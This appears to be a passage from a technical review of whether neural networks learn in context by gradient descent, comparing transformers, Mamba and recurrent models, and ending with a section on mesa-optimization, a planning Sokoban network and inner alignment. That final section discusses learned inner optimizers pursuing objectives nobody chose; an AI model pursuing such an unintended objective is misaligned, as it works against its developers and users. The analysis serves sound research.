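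The experimental results fit the broad pattern. With 32 labels, a transformer without softmax and a Mamba-2 without input-dependent updates scored far below the ideal, while the complete versions did much better. As Arda and colleagues raised the number of labels from 8 to 128, the smallest transformer width that scored 0.8 stayed between 10 and 24. Mamba-2 needed rapidly growing widths, and in at least one case none of the widths they tried reached the threshold. This failure is weaker evidence than the theorem, which shows that a small state cannot solve the task. A trained network that misses the threshold may have had enough state but not learned to use it.

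### Copying and recall

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) had already found this weakness in recurrent models by studying how models repeat a random string. A recurrent model can only repeat what its state contains. For a string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of $D$, the state must hold about $L \log_2 D$ bits, or the model will make a mistake more than half the time. For 300 random letters, that is about 1,410 bits. A two-layer transformer can copy the same string with a width that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, because it can still access the original tokens. It finds where the last few tokens it has written appear in the original and copies the token that comes next.

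These proofs count bits, so they assume that each number in the state has limited precision. Arda and colleagues' bound on the number of state entries does not need that assumption.

In practice, recurrent models usually have plenty of bits in their state. Jelassi and colleagues note that a state of 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Training seems to use this capacity poorly. Transformers with about 160 million weights learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from a hundredth of the examples that Mamba models of similar size needed. After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while the transformers' declined gradually.

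Models trained on ordinary text show the same gap. Jelassi and colleagues gave pretrained models an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million weights beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text than transformers of the same size.

Recall also matters for ordinary text prediction. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models, mainly to compare attention with gated convolutions, which multiply inputs together but mix tokens with fixed filters. They found that 82% of attention's advantage came from the 6.4% of tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same text but rarely in training, such as a character's surname after the first name. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million weights outperformed a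 convolutional model twenty times its size. The study did not include Mamba, whose input-dependent updates should help with recall, so the gap may be a different size for Mamba.

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, prove that a recurrent model can't fully make up for a small memory by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps let recurrent models solve more problems, but a model can't write down an item that its state has already lost. If the memory grows more slowly than the input, the model therefore still can't perform associative recall or decide whether a list of connections forms a tree, even though the second problem doesn't look like recall. Adding one transformer layer at the end of the network removes this limitation, and with intermediate steps the combined network can represent a solution to any problem that an ordinary computer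 can solve in polynomial time. This helps to explain why a single attention layer enabled Mamba to succeed in Park and colleagues' recall test, and why large hybrids such as Kimi K3 keep some layers of global attention.

Another experiment by Jelassi and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of what recurrent models lack. A model must find a short sequence in a string and output the tokens that follow it. Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on strings longer than those in training when the sequence came after the string, but handled them perfectly when it came first. The matching is the same in both cases, but when the sequence comes first, a model can check for it while processing the string and ignore everything else.

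The two families therefore differ more in their access to stored items than in their ability to fit a model in context. Oh and colleagues prove that Mamba needs about as many examples in the prompt as a softmax transformer, even on nonlinear targets. Linear regression suits a fixed-size memory especially well, because least squares needs only the two running sums that GRIL and the mesa-layer keep. For 20-dimensional inputs, these sums contain 230 distinct numbers, whether the prompt has 40 examples or 40,000. Phone-book lookup has no such fixed-size summary, because each new entry adds a number that the model may have to retrieve.

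## Whether large pretrained models learn this way

Developers do not train language models on lists of regression problems, so the match between small networks and gradient descent doesn't show how a model like GPT-3 learns from its prompt. The claim that language models learn in context by gradient descent has two versions. In the weaker version, as in the regression experiments, gradient descent adjusts a small temporary model held in the activations, such as a single matrix. In the stronger version, examples in a prompt change a language model's behaviour in the same way as fine-tuning on them would. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the model's own weights, usually on a small set of examples.

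Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, point out that "gradient descent" means very different things for a linear model and for a whole transformer. A linear model's gradient is a short sum of errors times inputs, while a transformer's takes a long calculation backwards through every layer. Most experiments on real language models test the whole-transformer version, because researchers can fine-tune a model and compare the results, whereas nobody knows where in a language model a small temporary model would be.

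### Comparing a prompt with fine-tuning

The best-known case for the stronger version comes from Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* They drop the softmax from an attention layer and split its sum into two parts, one for the tokens of the question, $X$, and one for the tokens of the examples, $X'$:

$$W_V X (W_K X)^\top q + W_V X' (W_K X')^\top q = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\, q$$

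$W_{\text{ZSL}}$ (for "zero-shot learning") is the matrix the layer would apply to the query $q$ if the prompt contained no examples. The examples add $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$, a sum of value-key products, and this sum has the same form as a gradient step on a linear layer. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values "meta-gradients" and describe GPT as a meta-optimizer.

The algebra is correct, but it holds for any attention layer without a softmax, including one with random weights. A real gradient step uses the errors between predictions and targets. Von Oswald and colleagues had to choose a particular value matrix to make the values equal to these errors, whereas in this rearrangement the values count as gradients whatever they contain. Evidence that large pretrained models learn this way therefore has to come from experiments.

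Dai and colleagues used two pretrained GPT models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights, and six text classification datasets. They ran each model without examples, with up to 32 examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on the same examples. To keep the comparison close, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, with one step per example, in the same order as in the prompt. They then measured how similar the effects of the prompt and the fine-tuning were:

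| Measure (average over six datasets) | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, share that the prompt also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention to the question's tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
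| Rank correlation of attention to the examples' tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

The two similarity scores in the middle rows are cosines, which equal 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A cosine of 0.186 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, so the two changes are only slightly aligned.

The first row depends heavily on the prompted model's overall accuracy, although it looks much stronger. On the film reviews of SST2, the prompt corrected 91.8% of the answers that fine-tuning had corrected in the smaller model. With the same prompt, this model answered 92.7% of all SST2 questions correctly, so that overlap would be unsurprising even if the two methods had nothing in common. On SST5, which has five possible answers, the overlap was 66.7% and the accuracy only 45.0%, so the two methods did tend to correct the same answers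 there, but this could be because some questions are easier than others.

The accuracies differ considerably. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy on SST2 from 70.5% to 73.9%, while the prompt raised it to 92.7%. If a prompt acts like fine-tuning, it acts like a much more effective form than the one tested here.

Dai and colleagues also tried to use their account to improve attention. By analogy with momentum in gradient descent, they added a fading average of past values to the attention output. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the average also gives recent tokens more weight, which they note helps language modeling anyway, so the improvement doesn't require the values to be gradients.

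Blaine, who runs an AI safety group in Tokyo, reviewed the work of Dai and colleagues alongside that of von Oswald and colleagues and found no convincing evidence for gradient descent in the activations. One problem is that Dai and colleagues list four properties that prompting and fine-tuning share, but three follow from the design of the comparison, which uses the same examples in the same order and limits the effects to keys and values. The fourth is that both perform gradient descent, which was the claim to be tested. Random changes are also a weak baseline. They usually make a model worse, and two changes that improve a model may resemble each other more than they resemble noise, whatever mechanism produces them.

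### Untrained models score about as well

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same 1.3-billion-weight model and found problems with both cosine measures.

Dai and colleagues rescaled every attention output to length one before computing how it changed. Deutch and colleagues show that this can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose that the original output $z$ has length one, and that the prompt and the fine-tuning each add a random vector of length $\sqrt{3}$ perpendicular to $z$, with the two vectors unrelated to each other. Both new outputs then have length two, so rescaling them to length one halves the part that came from $z$. Both measured changes now include the same loss of half of $z$, which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.25, higher than the averages that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the rescaling, the average similarity in the real model fell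 from 0.187 to 0.102.

The attention measure had a different problem. It compared the attention scores themselves rather than the changes in them. If neither the prompt nor the fine-tuning changes the scores much, both sets resemble the original scores and therefore each other. Comparing the changes instead reduced the average from 0.435 to 0.267.

Their most damaging result comes from a better baseline. A model with random weights cannot learn in context, so any similarity that it shows between prompting and fine-tuning must have another source. Deutch and colleagues tested a completely untrained model and one that kept only its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and normalization layers. Averaging their scores over the five datasets in this test gives:

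| Model | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

For attention output, the fully trained model scores no higher than the untrained one, so the similarity comes from the architecture or the measurement rather than from a learning algorithm acquired in training. The results for attention scores are less clear. The trained model scored higher on average, but the untrained one matched or beat it on two of the five datasets. Deutch and colleagues say that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones, which is true for attention output but too strong for attention scores.

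### Gradients come from later layers

The structure of a forward pass also gives reason to doubt that it could imitate fine-tuning. In a forward pass, information moves from earlier layers to later ones, so the examples can affect a layer only through the layers before it. Fine-tuning sends gradients backward from the error at the model's output, so the change to layer 5 of a 24-layer model depends on what layers 6 to 24 do. Deutch and colleagues call the restriction on the forward pass "layer causality", and ordinary fine-tuning violates it.

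Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent that follows the restriction. It converts each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, measures the prediction's error, and uses that error to update only that layer. On average over the six datasets, this raised the similarity to in-context learning from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention output and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores. These similarities are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that they rose merely because the layer-by-layer method makes larger updates.

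The method assumes that middle layers already contain a rough version of the final prediction. The tuned lens, which trains a separate linear readout on each layer to predict the next token, provides some support for this. Blaine doubts it shows that the model itself predicts step by step. As with probes in small networks, a readout can find information that the model doesn't use as a prediction.

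None of this refutes the weaker version of the claim, because a small temporary model has its own loss, and the gradient of that loss doesn't have to come from later layers. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each attention layer has all the information it needs to take its gradient step. Deutch and colleagues limit their conclusion to the stronger version, and they note that even there the measures assume one gradient step on every layer.

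### From regression to LLaMa

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, question both versions. They accept that some choice of weights lets a transformer imitate gradient descent, but argue that this is weak evidence about models trained on ordinary text. Like von Oswald and colleagues in *Uncovering*, they object that most of the regression experiments trained networks specifically to learn from examples. The next-token experiments in *Uncovering* partly address this objection, but their sequences still come from simple mathematical systems.

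Shen and colleagues also compare the hand-built weights with those of LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMa's size. The real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero. This difference is weaker evidence against the construction than it seems, because the number of zeros depends on the coordinates in which the network represents its tokens, and there is no reason to expect training to produce the coordinates that simplify the proof. For example, a two-by-two matrix with 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere represents the same operation after a 45-degree rotation of the coordinates, but all four of its entries are then 0.5.

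The construction scales its steps by $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples. Fixed weights cannot give the right factor for every prompt length, so a language model would need another way to adjust its steps. Softmax attention may provide one, since it averages over tokens instead of summing them.

Between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps, the weights of the language model GPT-J kept changing while its ability to learn from examples stayed about the same. Shen and colleagues conclude that a family of weight settings must support in-context learning, so a proof about one setting is not enough. That is a fair criticism of the proof, but many weight settings can also produce the same gradient step.

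### Does the order of examples settle the question?

Batch gradient descent gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but language models are known to be sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. Shen and colleagues prove that an algorithm equivalent to in-context learning must be equally sensitive to order, and conclude that in-context learning is probably not batch gradient descent.

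Deutch and colleagues point out that taking a step after each example, as Dai and colleagues did, easily avoids this objection. Even the small constructions depend on order when tokens can attend only to earlier ones, as in LLaMA. The objection therefore rules out exact batch descent but not gradient descent in general.

Shen and colleagues anticipated this and also tested order-dependent methods. They arranged eight examples from AGNews, a dataset of news articles labeled by topic, in ten different orders. They then measured how much LLaMa-7B's output probabilities varied across the orders, both with the examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning on them with several optimizers, including ones that process a few examples at a time. The prompted model was considerably more sensitive to order than any of the fine-tuned ones. Qwen-7B and GPT-J gave similar results.

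The comparison is still uneven because the fine-tuning made up to 200 passes through the eight examples, with the first measurement after 20, while a forward pass through LLaMa's 32 layers could perform far fewer steps. Shen and colleagues found that sensitivity to order fell as training continued, which makes sense, since a large model can eventually fit eight examples perfectly in any order. Fine-tuning for a single pass would be a closer match, and the result would probably depend more on the order of the examples.

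### Different outputs

Shen and colleagues then compared the predictions of LLaMa-7B on four datasets, with one, two, four or eight examples. To test the weaker version of the claim, they fine-tuned only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, because earlier work suggested that an inner model might be hidden there. Besides accuracy, they compared the ten tokens that each method ranked as most likely. This is a stricter test, because two methods can choose the same answer while ranking the alternatives differently.

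The prompted and fine-tuned models differed on every measure. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the ten most likely tokens less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. With a single example, at least one kind of fine-tuning matched the prompted model's accuracy on each dataset, but a different kind did so on each dataset. The gap was similar across four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

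Fine-tuning also needed much more data than prompting. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 69% on AGNews and from 49% to 75% on SST-2 when the number of examples increased from eight to 512. The prompted model achieved comparable accuracy with only a few examples. Shen and colleagues infer that the prompted model probably recognizes the task and uses what it already knows, instead of learning the task from scratch.

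This is good evidence that a prompt does not act like ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about whether the network trains a hidden inner model. Adjusting a value matrix to reduce the error of the whole language model is different from running gradient descent on a temporary regression inside the activations, even if that regression involves the value matrix. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible inner models, and they describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis. Dai and colleagues had listed the missing softmax as a limitation, writing that the real mechanism may be more complex.

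### Any context can be written as a weight change

The more recent *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) seems to bypass these experiments by proving an exact equivalence. A model with a prompt gives the same output as the same model without the prompt but with slightly different weights. This holds for real transformers, including their softmax.

In a transformer block, an attention layer passes its output to an MLP, whose first operation is to multiply by a weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for a query without the context, and $a_C$ the output with it. The aim is to change $W$ so that the MLP receives the same numbers from $a$ as it normally would from $a_C$. The smallest change that does this is

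$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Adding $\Delta W$ to the weights has the same effect as replacing $a$ with $a_C$, since $(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W(a_C - a) = W a_C$. $\Delta W$ is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank 1. Blocks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also need an added vector. Dherin and colleagues extend the proof to a full stack of such blocks, and *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the approach further.

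For example, let $W = (2, 1)$, and suppose the context changes the attention output from $(1, 2)$ to $(3, 1)$. The product with $W$ changes from 4 to 7. The formula gives $\Delta W = 3 \times (1, 2)/5 = (0.6, 1.2)$, so the new weights are $(2.6, 2.2)$. Multiplying them by the original $(1, 2)$ also gives 7.

This calculation assumed nothing about what the context contained. It would work equally well for a page of random letters or an untrained network. It also needed $a_C$, the attention output with the context, so one has to run the model with the context before computing the weight change that replaces the context. The formula describes the context's effect but doesn't explain how the network produced it.

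A learned model should also work for new queries, but the exact weight change is specific to one query. If another query has an attention output of $(2, 1)$ without the context, the new weights give 7.4 regardless of how the context would have changed that query's output, so that query needs its own weight change.

Dherin and colleagues then add the context one token at a time and write the resulting series of weight changes as gradient descent. They note that this is always possible. Any list of numbers can be written this way, because one can choose a new loss for each step. With a step size of 1, for example, going from 5 to 2 is a gradient step on the loss $3w$, and going from 2 to 9 is a gradient step on the loss $-7w$. Like the loss from which *MesaNet* derives linear attention, these losses have no minimum, and they do not measure how well the network is doing its task. For a linear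 attention layer with suitable weights, the steps do reduce a squared error, but this is essentially the construction of von Oswald and colleagues.

The paper's experiments are its more informative part. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples, and both reduced the error in similar ways. In another test, the researchers fitted a single weight change to replace a context for up to 100 queries at once, then tested it on new queries. When fitted on enough queries, it came close to reproducing the full model's predictions. This suggests that the context had supplied something like a reusable model. But the test used a single transformer block and linear regression, where gradient descent was already a good explanation.

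### Do language models use the labels?

If a language model ran gradient descent on the errors in its examples, wrong answers in the prompt should make its predictions worse. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) replaced the labels in prompts with random ones, and performance did not drop dramatically, according to Dherin and colleagues. An algorithm that learned only from the relation between inputs and labels would have had nothing to learn from these prompts. The examples must therefore have helped in some other way, perhaps by indicating the kind of text involved and the possible answers.

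Wei and colleagues later found that this depends on model size, and that larger models do start to learn from switched labels. To do so, a model has to follow the examples even when they contradict its prior knowledge, so recognizing a familiar task is not enough. The model still doesn't have to use gradient descent, since a Bayesian method or a simple lookup would also follow the labels.

A study of grammar offers some evidence that errors matter in in-context learning. English speakers can say "gave the girl a book" or "gave a book to the girl", and each verb has a bias towards one form. People who have just met a sentence are more likely to reuse its form, especially if that form was unusual for its verb. Psychologists explain this as learning from error, because a surprising sentence produces a larger error. *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, by Zhou, Frank and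 McCoy, reports the same effect in language models, and finds it is stronger in larger ones. This is consistent with gradient descent, but surprising evidence also has more influence on a Bayesian learner. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) uses causal methods to study verb bias in steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Such interventions can test whether a model actually uses a quantity.

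### Induction heads and function vectors

Other researchers start from mechanisms they have found inside language models, without assuming a learning algorithm. The simplest is the induction head, described by Olsson and colleagues. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later contains "Mrs" again. An attention head in an early layer has already marked "Okafor" as the token that followed "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head in a later layer attends to the token with that mark and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next.

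Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short stretch of training in which models also become much better at using earlier text. Their evidence for the connection is causal in small models but mostly correlational in large ones. Literal copying can't explain how a model completes "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", because the answer, "dog", does not appear in the prompt. Induction heads would have to match more abstract patterns, and Olsson and colleagues propose that some do.

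Function vectors fit this kind of prompt better. Todd and colleagues (2023) identified attention heads that carry information about the task and combined their outputs into a single vector. For a prompt with pairs such as "hot → cold", the vector would represent something like "give the opposite". When they added this vector to the activations for a new input that came with no examples, the model carried out the task, even in contexts unlike the original prompt. Hendel and colleagues (2023) found similar "task vectors". These experiments change the activations and observe the effect, so they provide causal evidence that the model uses the vector, which the similarity scores of Dai and colleagues do not.

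Function vectors suggest that many prompts, like the one with French words, only select a skill the model already has. But they don't rule out learning. The hidden rule in Garg and colleagues' regression task is a list of 20 numbers, so a network that had worked it out by gradient descent could also store it as a vector. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to find out how the model computes the vector from the examples, and in particular whether it compares predictions with answers and corrects the difference.

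### Pretrained Mamba and hybrid models

Dai and colleagues, Deutch and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues all studied transformers. Recurrent language models can also learn from prompts. Grazzi and colleagues gave pretrained Mamba models simple language tasks with a few examples each, and found they did about as well as transformers of similar size. This shows that a language model can learn from examples without softmax attention, but it doesn't show which algorithm the model uses.

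Dherin and colleagues suggest why older recurrent networks do worse. In their regression tests, the implied weight changes shrank towards zero as a transformer received more examples, but kept fluctuating when they replaced attention with a recurrent layer. This may reflect that particular layer more than recurrence in general, since Mamba and even the GRU can do well on regression.

Most of what researchers know about the inner workings of pretrained recurrent models concerns retrieval. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), Bick, Xing and Gu found that transformers and state-space models both develop the same two-part mechanism. A "gather" head collects the relevant information from a stretch of text, and an "aggregate" head combines what the gather heads have collected. Only a few heads do this, and a model can depend on them heavily. Switching off one such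 head in a reduced version of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B left it unable to retrieve the letter of the right answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 66% to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

State-space models have the same kinds of heads, but these spread their focus over neighbouring tokens, while a transformer's can pick out a single token. Replacing one of these heads with an attention head noticeably improved retrieval in a pretrained state-space model. In pretrained hybrids, the attention layers take over the aggregate role, although no one designed them to. The poor recall that theory predicts for recurrent models therefore seems to come mostly from a small part of the network, which helps explain why hybrids can work with so few attention layers.

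## What the findings imply for arguments about mesa-optimization

One could argue from the research on transformers that attention creates a specific AI risk, but each step of the argument is only partly right. The first step is that attention gives rise to optimization in the forward pass. The second is that this optimization is the mesa-optimization that Hubinger and colleagues warned about in 2019, so a transformer could end up competently pursuing an objective that nobody chose. The third is that only transformers carry this risk. If all three were right, the risk would already be shrinking in models such as Kimi K3, where recurrent layers have replaced most of the attention.

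### Whether attention is the source

The best support for tying optimization to attention comes from von Oswald and colleagues. In the 2023 abstract of *Uncovering*, they hypothesized that transformers owe their strong performance to "an architectural bias towards mesa-optimization". In their previous paper, on simple regression tasks, they had already written that "trained Transformers become mesa-optimizers".

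The abstract of the 2024 revision omits the phrase about an architectural bias. In it, von Oswald and colleagues write that minimizing next-token prediction error gives rise to the inner learning algorithm. This moves the emphasis from the architecture to the training, though it isn't a retraction, since people reword abstracts for many reasons. The newer wording fits the evidence better, because networks without attention can also learn in context when their training requires it. The original hypothesis concerned why transformers perform well, and it did not rule out the same bias in other architectures.

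The experiments that match gradient descent most closely are a poor basis for singling out transformers. They used linear attention, which is recurrent, and Zucchet and colleagues' gated recurrence learned the same gradient step without an attention layer. Softmax attention, which does separate a standard transformer from a recurrent model, matches gradient descent less closely.

A more defensible version of the premise is that attention makes inner optimization easier for training to find. Architecture clearly affects what training finds. RetNet, for example, nearly always memorized when memorizing was an option, and LSTMs never learned the weights that would have copied attention. But attention doesn't always have the advantage. The GRU beat one gradient step on regression, and Mamba solved the parity task that transformers failed to learn.

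### Recurrent networks that learn from reward

Before the transformer existed, recurrent networks were already running learning algorithms they had acquired through training. Von Oswald and colleagues describe research on such learning in transformers as building on earlier studies of recurrent networks.

Some of those studies used reinforcement learning. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) used an ordinary, slow reinforcement learning algorithm to set a recurrent network's weights, so that the network would acquire a second, faster algorithm that runs in its activations. The network receives the same inputs as a hand-written reinforcement learning algorithm: observations, its own actions, rewards, and a signal when an episode ends. It also keeps its state between episodes of the same task, so it can apply what it learned in one episode to the next.

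Suppose each task is a pair of slot machines, one of which pays out more often. After training on many pairs, a network could try both machines in a new pair, track the payouts in its recurrent state, and settle on the better machine without changing its weights. On small problems that were new to it, Duan and colleagues' network performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms with some guarantee of optimality. The method also worked on a larger task that required the agent to navigate by sight.

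*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) takes the same approach and stresses that the inner algorithm can differ greatly from the one that trained the network, with its own effective learning rate and way of exploring. In the slot machine example, the outer algorithm might need thousands of pairs to change the network's behaviour, while the inner one might switch machines after a few losses. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) calls the inner algorithm a "free-standing reinforcement learning algorithm". In principle, it approximates the best possible behaviour for the training tasks, provided that the network is expressive enough and training finds the best weights.

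Hubinger and colleagues cited Duan and colleagues' work as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. This evidence is in one respect weaker than that from regression, because good performance on new tasks doesn't show how a network achieves it. As in most of the regression experiments, the training also forced the networks to learn within each task. But these networks are closer to what the safety argument is about, because a reinforcement learning algorithm selects actions for the rewards they bring, whereas changing the world doesn't help an algorithm fit a line to examples.

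### A recurrent network that plans

The most detailed evidence of a learned inner process that selects actions comes from networks that play Sokoban. In this puzzle, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. It cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a recurrent network that plays the game well. The version studied has three convolutional LSTM layers, which give each square of the board its own memory units. It runs all three layers three times before each move. Its training is "model-free", meaning that nobody builds in a simulator to predict what a move would do.

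Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the activations of such a network. For each square, one linear probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if any. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square, yet it did far better than a probe that used the board directly. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves at the start of a level, the plans they decoded kept improving.

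To check whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vectors to the activations, marking the squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as the next step. With this change in the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

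In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 moves ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to change the predicted direction of a box, the agent's action changed to match in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked. The probe for the agent's own movements was also fairly accurate, but editing the activations it used changed the action in only 7.1% of cases. A probe can therefore recover a plan that has little direct influence on the network's next move.

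The network also sometimes walks in circles before a move it cannot undo. Its decoded plans change 60% faster while it circles than at other times, so the circling seems to give it more time to compute.

In the same 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They found no sign that the network represents each plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search in this sense. If they were right, the network would have plans without being an optimizer under the 2019 definition, which requires a search.

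Later work on the same network casts doubt on that conclusion. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm from the weights. The network stores its plans in particular channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board. One channel, for instance, is active at the squares from which a box will move right. The network starts routes at the boxes and the targets, and its weights extend them a few squares at a time until they meet. If a route runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can form.

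When a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress one another, and the route with the stronger activation wins. When the researchers deleted the weights responsible for this suppression in a level they had built with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. This is close to the mechanism for choosing between plans that the 2024 paper failed to find.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how much the channels matter by repeatedly erasing the memory of earlier moves stored in them. Erasing it in the 59 channels that hold plans reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing it in the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%, while erasing it in 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced the share by 41.3%. They found the same kinds of route-extending and suppressing weights in four other networks that they trained from different random starting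 points.

The 2025 paper presents this network as proof that "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist, but says that in-context regression in transformers "doesn't constitute agentic behavior". It also reports a small difference between the outer and inner objectives. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every move, but the activations that seem to act as the value of a route don't encode its length. The agent still usually takes shorter routes because they connect to a target sooner.

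This network has no attention, and a network may not need recurrence to form plans either. Bush and colleagues, and Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024, reported some evidence of plans in a ResNet, a convolutional network with neither attention nor recurrence.

### Four cases under the 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues count both learning and planning algorithms as optimizers because both search for whatever scores well on an objective, but they concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

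| Case | Search | Objective | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step from zero | One move from a fixed start | Implied by the update | Training |
| Least squares by a formula | None in the usual sense | Implied by the formula | Training, if a network learns the formula |
| Delta-rule layer | One step per token | The layer computes the error | Design |
| Sokoban network | Competing routes | Partly represented in the path channels | Training |

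A single gradient step is a weak candidate for mesa-optimization. With the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 5)$, the layer in effect moves the temporary weight from 0 to 1.2. It applies a fixed formula that happens to match the gradient of the squared error it is supposed to minimize, but it never computes that error or compares two weights.

The difference is clear if we try to give the layer another objective, such as minimizing absolute error. The gradient of the absolute error depends on each error only through its sign. Both errors are negative here, so with the same learning rate the weight would move to $0.2 \times (1 + 2)/2 = 0.3$. Changing a setting can't make a linear attention layer pursue this objective, because the layer has no operation that extracts a sign.

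This suggests a stricter test, in which a system counts as an optimizer only if one can give it a different objective. Without some such requirement, every program optimizes something, since one can always define a function that is highest when the program does what it does. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a bottle cap, whose behaviour is optimal for the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. But their definition doesn't require that an optimizer be redirectable, and this requirement is hard to make precise. A network might switch between squared and absolute error depending on the prompt, or a researcher might be able to switch it by editing one weight. If the switch took a thousand edits, it would be unclear whether the researcher had redirected the old optimizer or built a new one.

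A stack of layers is more reasonably described as an optimizer than a single layer is, because each later layer responds to the errors left by earlier ones. Ordinary training, the standard example of a base optimizer, also works this way.

The least-squares formula gives the best weight, $12/5 = 2.4$, without trying any others. Enough steps of gradient descent would give the same weight, and so the same predictions. A definition based on internal structure would count a network that takes many steps as an optimizer and perhaps exclude one that uses the formula, even though the two behave identically and would be equally safe. Hubinger and colleagues care about internal structure because they expect an optimizer to keep pursuing its own objective outside the training data, but in this case the two networks would behave the same there too.

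A delta-rule layer looks more like an optimizer because it computes an error, but its designers built the optimization in. Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction for TreeQN, an agent with a built-in tree search, which they describe as an optimizer by design. They worry about optimization that programmers never intended, and a delta-rule layer isn't an example. They also raise the problem of inner alignment, or how to make the inner objective match the outer one. Some of this problem remains for a delta-rule layer, because training still determines what the layer learns to predict.

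The Sokoban network comes closest to meeting the definition. It keeps several routes active, extends them, drops the ones that fail and selects among the rest, though nobody programmed it to do so. But it may not explicitly represent its objective. The 2025 paper describes the path activations only as similar to a value function. The preference for short routes exists only in the order in which routes connect, so on a strict reading that part of the objective isn't explicitly represented.

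### Objectives about data and goals about the world

If in-context regression counts as mesa-optimization, its objective is the squared error on tokens that have already arrived, and the inner process can reduce this error only by changing a matrix in the activations. Similarly, someone who fits a line to last month's sales isn't trying to raise sales. An inner objective of making future inputs predictable would reward steering users towards simpler messages, but the squared error on past tokens does not.

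Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world. Such optimizers also fail differently from the regression networks. Von Oswald and colleagues' trained layer only made worse predictions outside its training range, whereas the maze agent that had learned to reach red things would still navigate well, but to the wrong places.

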